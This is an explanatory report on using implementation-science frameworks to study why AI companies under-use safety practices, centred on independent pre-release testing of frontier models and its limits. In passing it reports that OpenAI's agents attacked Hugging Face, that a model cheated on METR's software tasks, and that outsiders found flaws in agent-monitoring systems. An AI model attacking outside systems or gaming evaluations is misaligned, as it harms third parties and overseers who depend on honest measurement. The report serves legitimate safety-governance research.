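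The first two examples come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies. One expert objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The index also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being graded. Such trials are proven only in the sense that they are a sound way to measure how much help a model gives. Nobody has shown that companies that run them release safer models.

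A company may be tempted to call an expensive method unproven, so somebody outside the company should classify the method and state beforehand what evidence would count.

### Has anyone tried this?

No published study seems to have used CFIR, COM-B or Normalization Process Theory to find out why AI developers leave safety methods unused. Preprint searches for all three, and a web search for CFIR, found only related work. The searches did not cover RE-AIM.

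Most related work concerns people who use AI. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* proposes using CFIR to study AI tools in development programmes, such as software that helps midwives spot high-risk pregnancies. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) applies COM-B to how employees learn to use generative AI. In *Behavior Matters*, Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) recommend COM-B for data scientists who build AI, but they report no field study.

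The closest precedent is in software security. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, used COM-B to interview 28 engineers and security specialists about why developers skip security practices, and derived 33 drivers of adoption in seven categories. They replaced the model's physical capability with technical and non-technical skills, because bodily ability hardly matters in programming. COM-B therefore seems to work as an interview guide for engineers, though we can't tell from interviews whether acting on the 33 drivers would produce more secure code.

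### Ranking the tools

The table ranks the tools by how much they could add to what is already known about AI companies.

| Rank | Tool | What it could add | Data needed | Who could supply the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RE-AIM | Which companies, teams and models a method covers | A list of all models, with dates of testing, first internal use and release | Companies, testers, regulators |
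| 2 | CFIR | Why one company uses a method and another does not | Interviews with managers, safety staff and lawyers; policies and budgets | Companies, outside assessors, former staff |
| 3 | COM-B | Why one engineer or manager skipped a step | A detailed account of one decision | The person concerned, colleagues, former staff |
| 4 | Normalization Process Theory | Whether a safety check has become routine | Repeated surveys, observation and records of the checks | Employees who do research, assessors working on site |
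| 5 | Readiness scales | Whether staff feel willing and able before a launch | A survey of many staff | Companies |
| 6 | Strategy compilations | Ideas for remedies | A diagnosis made with another tool | Whoever made the diagnosis |

RE-AIM comes first because outsiders can start counting external tests of AI models without the companies' permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 reports since March 2023, 12 are partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. This list is only a partial count because government institutes and other organisations also test models. Some companies make a full count difficult. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Google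 DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them.

The denominator is harder to get. Outsiders can count the models a company releases, but staff may use a model widely for weeks before release. Suppose a company builds ten models and outsiders test eight of them before release, but only two before staff start using them. Coverage is 80 per cent if the cut-off is release and 20 per cent if it is first use by staff. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and that OpenAI had finished those tests after a period of broad internal use. Companies could supply the dates in a survey. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the outside testers of its o3 model and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. But only five of the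 nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and the others may well test less.

CFIR could help explain the differences that a RE-AIM count shows. Researchers can rate some constructs from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave one company 25 per cent for having third parties repeat its evaluations, because its policy promised only to work with outsiders where the company thought this warranted. Another construct, relative priority, is hard to rate from a policy. Researchers need to know what happened the last time a safety test conflicted with a launch date, and only people who were there can tell them.

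COM-B is for the smaller question of why a particular person acts as they do. A product manager might launch a model before the testers' report arrives because she doesn't know a report is due, has no power to move the launch date, or expects a promotion for shipping on time. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a company-wide rating could hide all of them. COM-B is less useful if the decision was not hers to make.

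Normalization Process Theory addresses perhaps the most important question about a safety check, which is whether people still do it properly when nobody is paying special attention. It ranks fourth because the data are hard to get. Someone has to watch a team for months, and only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one way to get such data, insider action research, which follows a development team from within as it works out how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. An insider can see what outsiders rarely can, but may hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses the company.

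A related theory, the normalisation of deviance, needs less access. It describes how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety rules as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes coding successive versions of companies' safety policies and comparing them with incidents and competitors' moves. If deviance is becoming normal, the wording should grow more permissive over time, and if companies are learning, the thresholds should become stricter or more exact. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which fits the first prediction. But pause pledges are only one kind of clause, and a fair test would code each policy in full.

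Readiness scales are of little use here. They measure a belief that staff share, but a few leaders decide when to release a model. ORIC scores for confidence hardly differed between aid organisations, so they are unlikely to distinguish between a handful of AI companies. Strategy compilations such as ERIC may suggest remedies. One ERIC strategy, changing accreditation requirements, has an obvious counterpart in AI regulation. But a team needs a diagnosis before it can choose a strategy from the list.

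### A worked example: independent testing before release

In this example, the innovation is testing by an outside organisation before a company puts a model into wide use. Measuring fidelity requires a list of core elements. The four used here draw mainly on recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) and from the Future of Life Institute.

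| Core element | Full delivery |
|---|---|
| Timing | Testing ends before staff outside the development team use the model |
| Access | Testers can see whatever an employee studying the same question could see |
| Contact | Testers choose which staff to question |
| Publication | Testers decide what to publish, and the company can remove only sensitive details |

Testers can vary everything else, including the tests themselves, which have to suit the model.

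Current practice falls well short of this. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Charnock and colleagues report that most outside tests of advanced models take place through an external interface, which shows testers little of how the company uses and monitors the model. Access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a version without the usual safety restrictions and could read the model's raw reasoning. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

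In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised them "deep access", including source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. The terms are narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman had pledged in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assignment is smaller than the one METR had proposed, and that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Judged by the four core elements, OpenAI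 has adopted independent testing but delivers only part of it.

The inner setting is the company, including its developers, product managers, lawyers and executives. The outer setting contains the testers, competitors, customers and governments. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI linked its new agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary promise that it and other companies made in September. Testers who work inside a company's offices could be placed in either setting, so researchers should decide at the start which one to use. These testers belong in the outer setting if another organisation employs them and can withdraw them.

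The implementation outcome is the share of a company's new models whose testing met all four core elements. This figure should come from testers' records, because companies have an interest in reporting a high one.

Now suppose that researchers interview staff at four companies and rate the constructs from −2 to +2. **The companies and all the numbers in this table are invented.**

| | Company P | Company Q | Company R | Company S |
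|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with full testing | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Evidence base | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| External pressure | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Senior leaders' motivation | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Available resources | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Compatibility | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Relative priority | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Planning | +2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |

Compatibility, relative priority and planning distinguish P and Q from R and S. Money does not, because R has plenty and P is short of it. Leaders' good intentions don't either, because they are as strong at S as at P, and the evidence for testing is equally thin at all four. With only four companies, chance alone would make about one of the seven constructs appear to distinguish the two pairs.

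The interviews would have to show what the three low ratings have in common. Suppose that at R and S the product team sets a launch date before the lawyers start negotiating with a tester, which leaves only two weeks for testing. That would explain all three ratings. Both would then need to reach an agreement with the tester before setting a launch date. A larger testing budget at R or another speech from the chief executive at S would not help. The next table specifies that strategy on the seven dimensions that Proctor and colleagues recommend.

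| Dimension | Standing testing agreement |
|---|---|
| Actor | A named release manager who reports to the executive responsible for safety |
| Action | Opens access under a contract signed in advance, and sets no launch date until the testers have reported |
| Target | The release schedule and the product managers who control it |
| Timing | Starts on the day a model finishes training |
| Dose | Every new model, with at least six weeks of access |
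| Implementation outcome | Fidelity, as the share of models that meet all four core elements |
| Justification | The low ratings for planning and compatibility at R and S |

Charnock and colleagues suggest using two of its parts, contract templates and a company liaison, to reduce the time that assessments take from other work.

A hybrid type 3 study would compare this strategy with the usual practice of negotiating afresh for each model. Four companies are too few to randomise, so the researchers could randomise models instead. If each company produced six models in the study period, 12 would fall under the standing agreement and 12 under the usual practice, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. If 9 of the 12 models with the agreement received full testing, against 3 of the 12 without it, the difference would just reach statistical significance (p = 0.04). If the numbers were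 8 and 4, it would not (p = 0.22). The same lawyers and managers would handle both groups, and what they learned from the new arrangement could improve the old one, which would hide part of the effect.

The secondary outcomes would be measures of safety, such as the number of serious faults testers find before release and the number of incidents after it. Both are hard to interpret. For example, testers may find more faults because they search better or because the model is worse.

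Independent testing lacks the strong evidence that Curran and colleagues expect before a type 3 study. The best support is that one METR employee, in three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. This shows that outsiders can find things insiders miss, but not that testing reduces harm to people. A type 3 study could still be defended because the rollout is going ahead anyway, as it was with the VA's depression care. But since every model in the trial would get some testing, the study could show only how to get testing done properly, not whether it makes models safer.

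### Barriers change during a rollout

A study of AI in a hospital suggests that one round of interviews would not be enough. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, 2026) followed a department in Brisbane, Australia, that introduced software to mark possible abnormalities on chest scans. The researchers conducted 43 interviews with radiologists and radiographers before, during and after the rollout. They sorted the answers with NASSS, a framework for health technology that covers areas including the technology, its value, the people adopting it, the organisation and the wider system.

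| Phase | Interviews | Barriers | Organisational barriers | Technological barriers | Enablers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 56 | 26 | 12 | 18 |
| During the eight-week rollout | 9 | 55 | 14 | 31 | 14 |
| After | 18 | 82 | 18 | 41 | 33 |

Before the software arrived, nearly half the barriers were organisational, such as poor planning and a lack of training. During the rollout, more than half were technological. Staff complained about false alarms, too many extra images and poor links with other systems.

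The raw totals are misleading because the number of interviews differs between phases. Per interview, the researchers recorded 3.5 barriers before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 afterwards. Organisational barriers stayed at about 1.6 per interview before and during the rollout, then fell to 1.0. Technological barriers rose from 0.75 to 3.4 during the rollout, then fell to 2.3. When the software went live, the hospital still had its organisational problems and had acquired new technological ones.

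The two kinds of barrier also reinforced each other. Some staff did not know the software was in use, and there was little training, so radiologists were unprepared for its early faults. They still distrusted it after some of the faults were fixed. The gains came late, and 22 of the 33 enablers in the last phase concerned the technology, mostly because radiologists had found it useful as a second check on their own readings.

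The study covered one hospital, and only nine people took part in more than one phase, so some of the shift may reflect who was interviewed. The shift is still a good reason to repeat the CFIR interviews at companies R and S. Before the standing agreement starts, staff will probably talk about schedules and contracts. Once testers are at work, staff may complain about false alarms or reports that arrive too late to act on, and a strategy designed around schedules would not fix those problems.

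### What the tools would miss

CFIR studies compare sites, and there are few AI companies to compare. The Future of Life Institute graded nine, and an interviewee who described how one of them handles testing would be easy to identify even if unnamed. Someone at one of the VA's 155 medical centres could speak much more frankly because they would be harder to identify.

The companies also control outsiders' access. When METR and another research group investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, they had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because there was too much material to read. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages under the November agreements (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,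 Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She also said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. These limits most affect the use of Normalization Process Theory, because a routine, or its decay, would be easiest to see in everyday messages.

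People who do agree to talk have reasons to be careful. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, so a remark about a skipped test could become evidence. Rivals would also like to know how a company tests its models. Nurses in the hand-washing studies had something to hide too, but an observer could stand on the ward and count how often they washed their hands. Researchers studying AI companies would need an equivalent, such as system records of when testers gained access, and should use interviews to decide where to look.

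Fidelity is harder to define when the testing method changes with each model. METR began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. A tester who copied the previous protocol exactly could have produced a misleading number. Researchers would have to define the core of testing by its function, as some do with adapted therapies, and let testers decide how to fulfil that function. A fidelity score would then depend partly on judgement, which a company could dispute.

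A handful of executives make the decisions that matter most. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. If they did, researchers could end up basing their CFIR ratings on interviews with 30 engineers, none of whom made the decision. COM-B applies to executives as well as nurses, but few chief executives will agree to be interviewed. Board papers, or documents disclosed in court, would probably explain such a decision better than any of the six tools.
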